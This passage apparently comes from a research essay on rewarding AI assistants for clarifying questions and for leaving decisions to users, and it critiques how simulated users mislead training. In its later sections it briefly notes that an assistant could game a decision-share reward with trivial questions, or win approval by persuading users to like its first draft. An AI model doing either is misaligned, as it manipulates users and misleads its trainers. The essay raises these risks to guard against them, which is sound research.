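Most of these rewards compare a finished product with a target that the simulated user had from the start, so a question is valuable if it reveals part of that target. This suits a user who forgot to say that Ruth's speech must last three minutes. It gives the assistant a reason to hold back briefly, but only to complete the work more accurately.

Suppose the assistant asks what happened on the night of the flood, and the user writes the rest of the story themselves. CollabLLM's reward counts both the words the user writes and the words they have to read as a burden. In AskBench, an assistant would lose 2 points if it was still asking the user to choose between two openings at the end. *Asking What Matters* counts a question as unanswerable if the answer isn't in the original bug report, which rules out questions that make someone think of something new.

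The researchers acknowledge part of this. Zhao and colleagues note that their benchmark doesn't capture goals that evolve, and the October study lists uncertain and changing preferences as untested. That study also argues that clarifying questions can support authorship by letting the user make decisions the assistant would otherwise make. This is plausible, since an assistant that asks about the merger at least leaves that choice to the user. But the study couldn't test the idea, because its participants were copying a photograph they could see and had nothing to decide.

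Some training methods go beyond a fixed target. Empower teaches an assistant to stop where the user has a choice, and DiscoverLLM uses simulated users who work out what they want during the conversation. Neither measures whether the finished work reflects the user's own decisions.

### Rewarding decisions left to the user

One possible reward would count who made the decisions that matter to the user:

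reward = quality of the result + d × share of important decisions the user made − burden on the user

Here, d is how much this user wants to decide for themselves. Suppose writing Ruth's speech at once gives a quality of 1 and a burden of 0.1, and leaves the user with 10% of the important decisions. Offering two openings first gives a quality of 0.95 and a burden of 0.25, and leaves them with 60%. Writing the speech at once then scores 0.9 + 0.1 × d, and offering openings scores 0.7 + 0.6 × d. Offering openings is better when d is above 0.4. For a user who only wants a speech, d is close to 0 and the assistant should write it.

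The value of d has to vary between simulated users, even when their first messages are identical. If every user in training wanted to make decisions, the assistant could learn to offer choices even to people who only wanted a finished speech, much as AskBench's models learned to ask about some requests that were already clear. Including users who want a finished speech, users who are undecided and users who are practising would give the assistant a reason to find out which kind it is helping. CollabLLM's method could do this without a new training algorithm, by changing the simulated users' goals and how it scores each conversation.

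The share of decisions the user makes is harder to measure. An assistant could raise it by asking about trivial choices, so the measure would have to cover only choices the user cares about. A user can also pick from a menu without thinking. One way to check for this is to randomize the order of the options. If 70% of people choose the tribute whichever opening they see first, the choice probably reflects what they want. But if 70% choose whichever opening comes first, the assistant has effectively decided for them. This check needs many users, so it could test whether a reward is working but couldn't score a single conversation.

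When a user is practising, the obvious measure of the conversation's outcome is how well they do later without help. To measure this, a developer would have to wait and persuade users to come back. Simulated users can't replace real ones, because a language model playing a beginner can already write a speech.

### How simulated users can mislead

Simulated users often know more than real ones. Zhang and colleagues' models did better when they asked, even on questions with only one accepted answer. On these questions, Llama 2 had an F1 of 25.4 when it answered directly, compared with 38.3 for the model that always asked. The simulated user had seen the expected answer before replying. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply could still give a useful hint.

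Chen and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, their original model scored 20%. The trained model scored 26% with a weak simulated user and 46% with a stronger one. They interpret this as the model detecting gaps and using feedback well. But a person who asks a trivia question usually doesn't know the answer, so an assistant that learned to get facts from its user often couldn't do so in practice.

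Simulated users can also misrepresent how patient real people are. In the October study, some simulated users stopped answering after a randomly chosen number of questions. Training with them gave no clear advantage, even in tests with other impatient simulated users. Real participants instead answered fewer questions when the questions were better. The researchers suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough, and propose making simulated patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

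Another risk is that the assistant may learn one model's habits, because in Zhao and colleagues' setup the same language model plays the user, awards the points in training and grades the final test. Their checks with other judges suggest that the grades for final answers are stable, but they didn't check the judgements about questions in the same way. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using one simulator for training and another for testing.

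The most serious gap for half-formed work is that a simulated user with a fixed target can't be talked out of it. If the target is a formal tribute, the user will reject a light toast every time, so writing the toast too early does no harm beyond some extra reading. A real user might read the toast, stop thinking about the alternatives and type "perfect, thanks". An assistant trained only with fixed-target users would never encounter the way early completion can harm someone's ideas.

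Developers could make simulated users easier to sway, perhaps using data from experiments on how AI suggestions change people's opinions. But if the reward included the user's approval, the assistant could score higher by persuading users to like its first draft than by helping them decide. A safer reward would exclude approval and depend on whether the user would have made the same choice after seeing a different draft first.
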